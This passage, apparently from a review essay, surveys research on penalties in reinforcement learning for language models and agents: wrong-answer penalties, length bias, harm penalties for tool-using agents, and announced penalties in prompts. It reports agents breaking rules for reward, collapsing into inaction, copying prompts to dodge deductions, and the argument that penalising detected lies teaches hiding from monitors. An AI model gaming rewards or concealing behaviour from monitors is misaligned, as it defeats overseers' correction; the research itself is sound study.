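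Penalties alone are also slow to lead a model to a solution it rarely tries. If the right step has a probability of 0.001, halving the weight of a wrong step with a probability of 0.6 raises the right step's probability only to 0.0014. In *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), two small Qwen2.5 models trained with wrong answers alone scored 0% on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, they scored 37.7% and 71.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training with wrong answers alone reached 55.3% and 76.0%, close to GRPO's 55.9% and 78.2%.

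Samineni and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need correct answers as a guide. A low starting score cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller model also began at 0.07% on GSM8K. That model may have been able to solve the problems but not present the answers in the required form.

### New ability or better use of existing ability

These results are part of a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more likely to use solutions they could already produce.

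A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues started the dispute. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found trained models do better than the original models when given one attempt, but the original models catch up and overtake them as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model solves every problem 10% of the time before training. After training, it solves half of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. Yue and colleagues concluded that the correct solutions were already present in the original model and that training only made it produce them more often.

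Later work has looked for changes inside the model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on GSM8K at 13 saved stages of training. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier could tell early stages from late ones at the final answer (0.93) but hardly at all during the reasoning. Training apparently changed how the model produced its answers more than how it represented errors.

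Bangera and Gupta also report that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The high starting figure supports this claim, but the rise, about three of the test's 128 problems, does not. The earliest stage they studied came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they did not observe the beginning of that training.

Wen and colleagues object to pass@k because a model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and pass@k counts this as a success. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K (short for "chain of thought"), requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, using another language model to judge the reasoning. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at up to 1,024 attempts. They also cite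 other researchers who found gains in ordinary pass@k over the same range, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

They also prove that rewarding right answers can favour sound reasoning, even when the reasoning itself isn't checked, if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose that half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use faulty reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49. The average advantage is then (0.9 − 0.6)/0.49, or +0.61, for sound reasoning and −0.61 for faulty reasoning.

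The proof is compatible with both sides of the dispute, since it describes training that makes some of the model's existing ways of reasoning more likely. The experiment is stronger evidence for new ability. However, the judge has to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning, so a trained model could improve its score partly by writing out more of its steps.

Whether this training teaches a model anything new also depends on what counts as new. A model that finds a solution once in ten thousand attempts can already solve the problem in some sense, but someone who asks it once will almost never get that solution. Zhu and colleagues' model improved from 63.2% to 75.7% on MATH without declining any questions, which is a real gain in skill as measured by forced-answer accuracy. Its pass@256 did not change, which suggests that the penalty made the model more reliable at producing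 solutions it could already find.

### How penalties lengthen wrong answers

Reasoning length is an unreliable measure of effort, partly because penalties can lengthen answers without improving the reasoning.

GRPO gives each response one advantage and then averages the training signal over the response's tokens. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token of the short answer receives −0.01 and each token of the long one receives −0.001, so training discourages the wording of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. For right answers, the averaging favours short responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and also found it in five popular implementations of PPO.

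Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In a comparison on MATH problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses kept getting longer under GRPO even when the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO reached similar performance with much shorter wrong answers. Its responses still grew while the reward was rising, so the length bias explains only part of the growth.

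Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute this account. They point out that a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by, so the division alone does not explain why answers get longer. They emphasise the token that marks the end of every finished response. Penalising a wrong answer makes that token less likely at that point, so the model is more likely to keep writing in later attempts.

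For PPO, their explanation does involve averaging. PPO usually applies the full final reward to the last token, and each earlier token gets 95% of what the next one gets. In any long response, these shares add up to about 20 times the final reward, so a final penalty of 0.5 has a total effect of about −10. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, this is −0.01 per token, and over 10,000 tokens it is only −0.001.

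To test this, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. As its responses grew longer, the training loss (the quantity that the algorithm minimises) fell. This correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because the loss is divided by response length and would fall whatever made the responses longer. The growth itself is stronger evidence, because training could not have been reinforcing reasoning that worked when the model never found a right answer.

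With GRPO, training on four unsolvable problems had the opposite effect. Equal rewards produce advantages of zero, so the model was trained only on the KL penalty for drifting away from the original model. Responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

Other experiments link longer answers to training on failures. Samineni and colleagues found that wrong answers on Countdown eventually became much longer when training included failed attempts. When training used only successful attempts, right and wrong answers stayed similar in length. *R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the first 100 steps of GRPO, where wrong answers to 100 GSM8K problems grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212.

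The length bias does not necessarily explain differences in accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong answers, and found the same performance trends with and without Liu and colleagues' correction.

Wrong answers also tend to be longer in finished models. Fatemi and colleagues report that, on a set of 500 MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,204 tokens for right answers and 10,436 for wrong ones. Hard problems probably account for part of this gap, since they take longer reasoning and lead to more errors.

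The same penalty can accompany shorter answers when the model sometimes succeeds. Fatemi and colleagues further trained two reasoning models with PPO on just eight MATH problems, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. These are the results for the larger model.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Average tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
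| MATH-500 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| Science questions from MMLU | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

They describe accuracy as preserved, and the average did rise slightly, but only because of the science questions. Accuracy fell on every mathematics test for both models, by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary, though perhaps not all of it.

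### Length penalties as a price on effort

Many designers deduct points for length to save computing time. The goal is then to maximise

$$E[R - cT]$$

where *R* is the reward for the answer, *T* is the number of tokens and *c* is the price per token. This price plays the same role as the effort cost *k* in the model of effort and exit. At *c* = 0.0001, a right answer worth 1 point is worth nothing after 10,000 tokens of reasoning. At *c* = 0.001, it is worth nothing after 1,000. A fixed price therefore weighs most heavily on hard problems, where a quick guess may earn more than a careful solution.

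GRPO makes this worse. If every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the length penalty. For two wrong answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty per token, *c*, is 0.0001 or 0.001. Even a tiny penalty therefore pushes the model at full strength to fail quickly on problems it cannot yet solve. A short guess then plays much the same role as "I don't know" does under a penalty for errors.

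Some designs avoid this. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies its relative length penalty only to right answers and adjusts it to the difficulty of the question. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) also compares lengths among right answers, and centres the penalty on zero within each group. The gains for shorter answers then cancel the losses for longer ones, so the model can raise the group's total reward only by becoming more accurate.

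*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) rewarded a model for the quality of its reasoning about sound recordings. Without a length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. Plain GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, made responses extremely short. Training on failures therefore does not always lengthen responses.

*e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed length penalty with a limit that depends on the problem. The prompt states an effort level *r* between 20% and 100%, for instance "Let's spend 50% effort." A right answer earns 1 point only if it is shorter than 2.5 × *r* × the average length of the right answers in the group. At 50% effort, the limit is 5,000 tokens if right answers average 4,000, and 1,000 tokens on an easier problem where they average 800. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length, so a group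 without a right answer creates no pressure to be brief.

The researchers trained four reasoning models this way and measured how many times fewer tokens each needed to match its original accuracy.

| Model size (billion parameters) | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 32 | not matched | 2.0 | 2.1 |

On MATH-500, the largest model used 3.7 times fewer tokens, but its accuracy was 3 percentage points below the original even at full effort. Larger models gained less, which suggests they had less unnecessary reasoning to cut.

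Kleinman and colleagues then compared their adaptive limit with fixed penalties per token on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each prompt made a right answer worth between 1 and 5 points, and a higher value lowered the penalty in proportion. With a base penalty of 0.0001, training shortened responses and raised accuracy above its original level, but the model did not adjust to the number of points. With a base penalty of 0.001, it did adjust, but its responses stayed below 2,000 tokens on every test and its accuracy dropped considerably. With the adaptive limit, both length and accuracy rose with the number of points over a wider range.

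The comparison covers only two penalties, one ten times as large as the other, and a penalty in between might have done better. It still illustrates how hard it is to choose a fixed penalty, since the smaller one worked well for accuracy but gave the user no control.

After adaptive training, models generally used more tokens and answered more questions correctly at higher effort levels, even in subjects outside mathematics. Length can therefore indicate effort when the same model answers the same questions at different settings. It is a poor guide across models, since the trained ones matched their original accuracy on most tests with half the tokens or fewer. The savings sometimes came with lower accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on law-school admission questions but did worse on GPQA and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

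## Tool-using agents trained with penalties for harmful actions

A language model that can run commands, click buttons or make phone calls can do harm while achieving a good result. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that phones a bank to settle a billing dispute. The agent might call outside business hours, ring a customer who has declined contact or skip the bank's identity checks, and still get the bill corrected. If the reward is 1 for a settled dispute and 0 otherwise, an attempt that breaks these rules earns as much as one that follows them. If breaking rules settles more disputes, training makes the agent break them more often.

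Li and Shi call these rules outcome-neutral because following them does not determine whether the task succeeds. A penalty for breaking them therefore adds information that the result does not contain, whereas models trained on their wrong answers learn only from the result. An agent can also often avoid the penalty by finishing the same task with different actions, while a model that answers questions has to be right or decline.

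### A separate score for each action

In Li and Shi's method, as in GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and a test at the end gives each attempt an outcome reward. A program with fixed rules also checks each action against the state of the environment just before the action. An action that breaks a rule, such as deleting a database, receives −λ, and one that meets an obligation, such as reading a file before overwriting it, receives +β. Both scores apply only to that action's tokens, so a penalty discourages the specific command and not the whole attempt.

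The algorithm normalises these path scores and the outcome rewards separately, then combines them. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and one of the successes breaks a rule that carries a penalty of 0.1. The table shows the advantages if both parts use GRPO's formula and have equal weight. For simplicity, it applies the path score to the whole attempt.

| Attempt | One combined score | Outcome only | Path only | Sum of outcome and path |
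|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, rule broken | +0.89 | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| Success, no rule broken | +1.10 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Each failure, no rule broken | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

When success and the penalty are combined into one score, the small penalty hardly matters, and training reinforces the successful attempt that broke a rule almost as much as the one that didn't. Normalising them separately makes the penalty outweigh the success. The actual method applies the negative path score only to the offending command, so the useful steps of that attempt can keep their positive advantage. In a test on file-handling tasks, merging the rule scores into one total doubled the number of attempts the agent needed to reach a set success rate.

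### Learning when every attempt fails

Group-relative training learns only from differences within a group, which Li and Shi express as a variance. Let *O* be the outcome reward and Φ the path score, with weight β. The variance of the total reward *R* = *O* + βΦ is

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, *O* is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero. The agent would learn nothing from the group without a path score, which keeps the middle term. If one of four failed attempts deletes a directory and loses a point for it, that attempt receives an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, so the agent learns to avoid the deletion before it has learned to do the task.

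Groups of failures with identical rewards are common on hard tasks. In a chain of four file operations that the untrained model completed about 8% of the time, 65% of updates under outcome-only training came from such groups. With path scores, which here included both credits and penalties, the share fell to 8%.

However, the path score also gives no training signal when every attempt in a group breaks the same rule equally often, or when none breaks it. Li and Shi argue that groups early in training usually contain both compliant and rule-breaking attempts, because agents easily stumble on bad actions. But after outcome-only training, their agents broke rules in nearly every attempt, so compliant actions may sometimes be too rare to learn from. Li and Shi therefore add a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour to the training.

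### The shell-command test

The most direct evidence on effort comes from TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real system inside an isolated container. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a penalty for destructive commands and compared this method with outcome-only training. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations where Li and Shi report them.

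| | With the harm penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |

The agent took about three times as many productive actions, which gave it more opportunities to do harm, yet it committed fewer than a fifth as many violations. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to 0.05. Passivity cannot explain this drop, because an agent that had merely become passive would also have taken fewer productive actions.

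It is less certain that the penalty itself made the agent more active, because discouraging destructive commands does not directly encourage useful ones. Li and Shi's full training method also gives credits for compliant actions and includes demonstrations, and the shell comparison does not separate their effects from the penalty's.

In a second experiment, Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software. The path scores gave credits for running tests and making edits, and penalties for repeating failed commands and editing without testing. Productive actions stayed at about 1.5 per attempt under outcome-only training but reached 6.5 and 11.4 in two runs with path scores. Li and Shi acknowledge that part of this rise follows directly from rewarding those actions. They consider the fall in penalised behaviour better evidence, although training targeted that directly too.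 The agent solved almost no tasks under either reward.

The extra activity did not raise success in the shell test either. A rough 95% interval for the change in success, based on the reported spread between runs, runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 7. An agent that solves about one task in ten also has little room to do worse. With so many failures, outcome-only training gave the agent little to learn from, so the comparison partly measures the effect of having a useful training signal at all.

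Success was higher on a set of system-administration and customer-service tasks that the researchers designed. The rules included checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that had just been refused. The share of attempts that broke no rules rose from near zero to nearly 100%, while success stayed high. The number of actions hardly changed, so the agent was choosing different actions rather than taking more of them. The result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The heading of the results chart lists three training runs, but its caption lists five.

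All of these tasks are substitutes for the real phone calls that motivated the method. Li works at Pine AI, whose product makes such calls for customers. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction. Both facts make a replication by other researchers more valuable, though neither makes the results wrong.

### Collapse into inaction

If a reward function contains only penalties, the highest possible return is 0, and an agent can get it by doing nothing. Li and Shi tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model to prove competition theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. One version of training penalized the model for each step that Lean rejected and gave no reward for progress or success. In all three runs, the share of theorems proved fell to essentially zero.

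Adding a credit for progress to the same penalty did not reliably help. Two of the three runs still collapsed, and the third reached complete success. Every run under three other reward schemes, none of which included a penalty, kept making progress.

These results confirm the arithmetic prediction for a penalty used on its own. They are weaker evidence about how to prevent collapse, because none of the five schemes combined this penalty with an ordinary outcome reward. Rejected proof steps also do no harm. They are failed attempts at the task itself, so penalising them is closer to penalising wrong answers than to penalising file deletion.

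A similar collapse occurred in simulated airline customer service. Li and Shi used general rules of good order, such as confirming before calling the booking system. The easiest way to avoid breaking that rule is never to call the system, and within a few updates the agent stopped calling it. Since their standard method keeps the outcome reward, this suggests that an outcome reward does not always prevent inaction.

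More specific rules avoided the collapse. One required the agent to look up a reservation before changing it, which it had to do anyway to make the right change. Others prohibited changing basic-economy tickets or using payment methods missing from the customer's profile. But these rules did not improve on outcome-only training. Over 20 updates, the average training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the prohibitions. A penalty can therefore slow an agent's progress at its task even if the agent keeps working.

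### Four design rules

From these experiments and the variance formula, Li and Shi derive four rules for penalties.

Designers should penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because an agent penalised for every unproductive step can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. This rule isn't sufficient. In the airline agent, a penalty on a specific action still caused a collapse when the agent could do without that action and had no easy compliant alternative.

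The outcome reward should remain the main reason to act. But when every attempt in a group fails, the outcome reward provides no training signal. Suppose an agent does harm in two of four failed attempts and loses a point for each, works carefully in the third, and does nothing in the fourth. The harmful attempts each receive an advantage of −1 and the other two +1, so training reinforces doing nothing as strongly as careful work.

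The third rule addresses this by pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. If the careful attempt in this group earns a credit of 1 point, its advantage rises to +1.51 and the idle attempt's falls to +0.30. Li and Shi report that without the credit, agents learned compliant behaviour more slowly and less reliably.

The fourth rule is that the agent must sometimes try the compliant action, and the score must be hard to exploit. To test the first part, the researchers built a task that required the agent to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported a successful write but changed nothing. The model never tried the required steps, so every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded every time on held-out tasks.

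To test the second part, Li and Shi replaced the rule program with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. In a customer-service task, the model detected every violation, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. But training with this judgement as the penalty left about 0.94 violations per attempt and no successes. The rule program reduced violations to 0.38 ± 0.44 and gave a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47 over three runs. That success rate matches one run that always succeeds and two that never do, although Li and Shi call the rule program decisive in every run.

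The main test of the full recipe used the designed tasks, with five runs per version. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules. Training with an outcome reward and a penalty, but without credits or demonstrations, did not reliably produce agents that both solved the tasks and followed the rules. The full recipe did, and it phased out the path scores once the agents had learned to comply. The penalty alone therefore does not explain all of the method's results, even though the method is named after it.

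### Compared with rewards for progress

A designer can use the same checking program to reward progress. In the theorem-proving tasks, Lean counts the goals that remain to be proved, and the agent received a reward for each verified drop. The researchers call this count a potential, but potential-based shaping also requires subtracting reward when the count rises, which a bonus given only for drops would not do.

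On algebra theorems, the 4-billion-parameter model took an average of 4.4 updates to reach 90% success with progress credits and 7.0 without them. The 30-billion-parameter model took 5.4 with credits and 8.5 without, but three of the five runs without credits became unstable and failed. A more stable training algorithm prevented these failures but needed 19.2 updates. All the runs that finished ended at or close to 100% success, so the credits made learning faster and more reliable but did not change what the models could eventually do.

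Progress credits did not help with software repair. The obvious measure of progress is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes. Two thirds of the 48 problems the researchers examined had only one relevant test, so partial progress was impossible. In 156 attempts at the remaining problems, a 30-billion-parameter model never passed any of the tests. Every one of those attempts scored zero, and by the variance formula, a score that is the same for every attempt is useless.

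Penalties had the advantage on bugs the model couldn't fix, because it could still be penalized for repeating a failed command or editing a file without testing it. But they only taught the model how to work on these bugs, not how to fix them.

### Penalties that add up

Several small deductions may together outweigh the reward for doing the task. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social-media posts. The model did not use tools, but tool-using agents often face the same kind of reward, with separate deductions for many faults. Typical rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 points. The model lost 0.2 to 0.3 points for repeating its prompt and smaller amounts for repetition within a post, suspicious patterns, empty responses and similarity to its other attempts.

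The model began to repeat its prompt, and later the standing instructions included in every training example. Copying was apparently safer than original writing, which could incur several deductions. In an earlier run, all eight attempts at a task had become the same bare headline and link, which left no differences to learn from. The model still produced text but had stopped doing the task, which amounts to inaction.

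Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the maximum total penalty below half of a typical positive reward. They did not run a controlled comparison. They give the original maximum as 0.85 points in one place, but elsewhere they give it as 2.8 and the maximum after the cut as 0.85. Even 0.85 exceeds the largest typical reward, so their system did not meet the limit they recommend.

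Penalties can also differ according to the damage. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained an evaluator that approves or rejects each click a web agent proposes, to protect it from fake download buttons and other deceptive designs. A correct judgement earns the evaluator's stated confidence γ, a number between 0 and 1. A wrong one earns

$$-\alpha \cdot \omega \cdot \gamma$$

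where α adjusts for how ambiguous the case is and ω is the severity. Rejecting a legitimate click has a severity of 1, and approving a deceptive one has a severity of 10.

With α = 1 and the same stated confidence for either label, an evaluator that must label a click as legitimate or deceptive should approve it only if the probability that it is legitimate is above 11/13, or about 85%. With equal severities, the threshold would be 50%. As with the ransomware detector, unequal penalties mainly mean that the evaluator needs stronger evidence before risking the more dangerous mistake. An unsure evaluator can also reduce its possible loss by stating low confidence.

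The rate of fatal errors, in which the evaluator approved a deceptive click, was 9.75% with the full reward and 27.53% without severity weighting. The evaluator also judged correctly slightly more often with the weighting (55.9% against 51.4%), so it did not reduce fatal errors just by making more mistakes of other kinds.

With the trained evaluator, one small web agent completed 28.0% of 200 tasks, up from 6.5%, but it also fell for a deception in 5.5%, up from 2.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in deceptions to overconfident judgements in borderline cases. Successes rose faster, so among tasks that ended in either success or deception, the share of deceptions fell from 24% (4 of 17) to 16% (11 of 67). When the researchers also gave the evaluator written guidance based on its past mistakes, success rose to 33.5% and deceptions fell to zero.

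A poor evaluator can make a system too cautious. A stronger agent completed 43.5% of tasks on its own. With guidance and a small evaluator, its deception rate fell from 23.5% to zero, but its success rate also fell, to 35.5%. With a larger evaluator, its deception rate fell to 1.5% and its success rate rose to 58.0%.

### Penalties for unneeded authority

An action may be harmful in one task and necessary in another. An agent asked to suggest a correction to a file should not edit it, but an agent asked to make the correction must. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, therefore penalise only authority beyond what the task requires. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside services.)

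A program rates every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting changes. It rates the action once before execution and again from the observed effects, and keeps the higher value. The excess on each dimension is the highest rating over the whole attempt minus the level the task requires. If a task requires a rating of 0.3 for changing data and the agent reaches 0.8, the excess is 0.5. The agent gets no extra reward for staying below the required level.

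Tu and Tu's reward gives 0.60 points for completing the task and 0.20 for gathering sufficient evidence, and subtracts points for excess authority, blocked actions, forbidden reads, malformed commands and needless steps. A clean success scores about 0.80 and doing nothing scores 0, so an agent that can do the task gains much more by working cleanly than by staying idle. If severity runs from 0 to 1, a success that includes a blocked action of maximum severity scores at most 0.05. Tu and Tu deliberately give up potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same, because they want to change it.

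Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 1,500 tasks and tested on 500 others. Safe success, which requires completing the task without excess authority, rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks, as total success rose from 68.9% to 99.3%. Successes with excess authority fell from 4.56% of all attempts to 0.79%. The agent therefore cannot have reduced harm by refusing to work.

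The experiment does not show how much the penalty contributed, because Tu and Tu compared the trained model only with the untrained one. Rewarding only success on the same tasks might have produced much of the gain in success, and perhaps some of the fall in excess authority. The headline figures also come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of test tasks, the three runs reached 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% safe success, up from 61.7% before training.

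The learned restraint did not always carry over to other settings. On ToolPrivBench, an independent test in which a low-authority tool is always sufficient, the trained model chose a tool with more authority than it needed in 45.0% of cases, compared with 45.2% before training. An explicit instruction to limit its authority reduced this to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the untrained one. After further training on 400 tasks, half of them modelled on this kind of problem, the rate without the instruction fell to 38.1%. The number of completed tasks rose from 514 to 533 out of 544, so again the agent had not become more restrained simply by doing less.

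### A charge for excess searches

Some designers penalise activity itself because it takes time and computation. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches for information before answering. Its correctness reward, F1, measured the word overlap between its answer and the right one. The agent also earned points for basing answers on the retrieved text and lost points for excess searches, duplicate queries and malformed commands.

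At first, Verma added these terms together. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent made about one query per question, as a charge for searches would encourage, although Verma's commentary describes it as searching a lot. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum response length didn't solve the problem, because the agent could still earn reward for good habits without answering correctly.

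Verma then made the other terms depend on correctness:

$$\text{reward} = F1 + F1 \cdot \sigma(F1) \cdot (\text{grounding} - \text{charges})$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and grounding is the credit for using retrieved text. The factor in front of the bracket is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a completely right one. If three extra searches add a total penalty of 0.3 points inside the bracket, the agent loses about 0.22 points when its answer is right and nothing when it is wrong. As with length penalties that apply only to right answers, the agent gains nothing by giving up early on a hard question.

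According to Verma, this change stopped the agent from sacrificing accuracy for the other terms. When he removed all of the behavioural terms, the agent made many more searches without answering more questions correctly. This suggests that some penalties can reduce wasted activity without reducing useful effort. But the run in which he removed only the penalty for searches stopped at about step 250, too early to show that penalty's effect.

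### Penalising an act or getting caught

The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* raises a more general objection to penalties for bad behaviour. A reward function can respond only to detected lies, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Penalising what a monitor detects can therefore teach a system to hide its behaviour instead of changing it. The essay argues this point but does not test it experimentally.

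The severity of the problem depends on which bad acts the monitor misses. If it misses acts at random and detects a share *d* of them, the expected penalty per act is *d* × λ, where λ is the penalty for a detected act. With λ = 10 and a detection rate of 30%, each bad act loses 3 points on average, and the designer can compensate by raising λ. But if the monitor never detects a certain kind of bad act, the expected penalty for that kind is zero at any λ, and a larger λ makes it more attractive relative to the kinds the monitor detects.

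The gap between the harmful actions an agent takes and those that are detected narrows when a program can check the actions. The rule program in Li and Shi's method examines every action, so it can detect a prohibited command each time the agent issues it. Tu and Tu go further by checking changes to files and service records after each action and by penalising attempts that the environment blocked. These checks detect nearly every instance of the harms they cover.

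The checks cover only what somebody thought to specify. Li and Shi wrote most of their rules by hand, and in the airline task, no rule could specify which of several permitted changes the customer wanted. The model's own judgement predicted such failures better than the rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23 (F1 combines the share of failures a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct). But when the researchers used that judgement as the training reward, the agent's success fell to zero. Lying is similarly hard to cover with rules, because no program can check every statement against what the system believes. This limitation is therefore most serious for the harms that are hardest to define.

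## Released models that are told of a penalty or scored with one

A penalty applied during training changes the model, but telling a finished model about a penalty does not. A user can write in the prompt that a wrong answer will lose 10 points, but the model never receives the deduction. The warning is only information, so its effect depends on how training taught the model to respond to such statements. A tester can also deduct points afterwards without telling the model, which changes its ranking but not its answers.

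### Telling a model what an error will lose

Besides training their own models, Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 released ones on questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They told each model that it could decline to answer, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and that it should maximize its expected score. A control version of the prompt mentioned no penalty.

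The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Neither figure changed much as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. The next table shows the effect on a hypothetical model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time.

| Announced penalty | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Average score if the model always answers |
|---|---|---|
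| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.4 |
| 25 | 96% | −1.6 |
| 100 | 99% | −9.1 |

Declining everything scores 0, so answering everything is a sensible policy at the two lighter penalties and a very bad one at the two heavier ones. Yet the released models behaved almost the same at all four. Models trained for long reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, had no advantage, and in some cases accuracy fell as the penalty rose. When told of the penalty, the models kept answering and their error rate did not fall, so there is no sign of extra effort either. People in the Stroop experiments, by contrast, slowed down and became more accurate within seconds of seeing a higher penalty.

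Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that rewarded any answer over none. They cite several earlier studies in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to abstain. Overconfidence could also produce the flat line. A model that puts its chance of being right at 99.5% on every question should answer even when an error loses 100 points. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could ask each model for its confidence and check whether low confidence predicts errors. If it does, the model has the information it needs to decide when to abstain but fails to use it.

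### Promised pay

Economists use short, tedious tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table, to measure how hard people work for money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They were mainly concerned that participants in online experiments might hand the work to a chatbot, but they also tested whether a promise of money changes how well a model performs. They varied whether the prompt specified pay for each right answer and whether it asked the model to act like a human participant, and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt. None of the variations changed performance significantly.

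The models had little room to improve on half of the tasks. They solved every addition problem and at least 90% of the problems in three other tasks. But they solved only 25% of the sudokus, counted the zeros correctly 27% of the time and copied strings of special characters correctly 37% of the time, so more care might have helped on those tasks.

The design limited how much care a model could take. Belotti and colleagues had already set models with adjustable reasoning effort to high, and they counted any response over 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, as wrong. A model that reacted to the money by thinking longer could have exceeded this limit and lost marks. The result is therefore stronger evidence about short tasks than about long ones. The experiment also promised only rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about penalties.

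### Threats, rewards and discouragement

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of prompts, including threats. The sentence placed before the task might, for example, promise a $1,000 reward, threaten punishment, appeal to guilt or call the task meaningless. Another language model then rated the result for quality and effort. The five models tested are old (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral), so the results may not hold for current ones.

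When a model could choose between two tasks, it chose a task more often if the prompt attached money or a threat of punishment to it. The effect of the threat is odd because, if the punishment is for failing at the task, a system that avoids punishment should choose the other one. The models may have treated the threat as a sign that the task was important.

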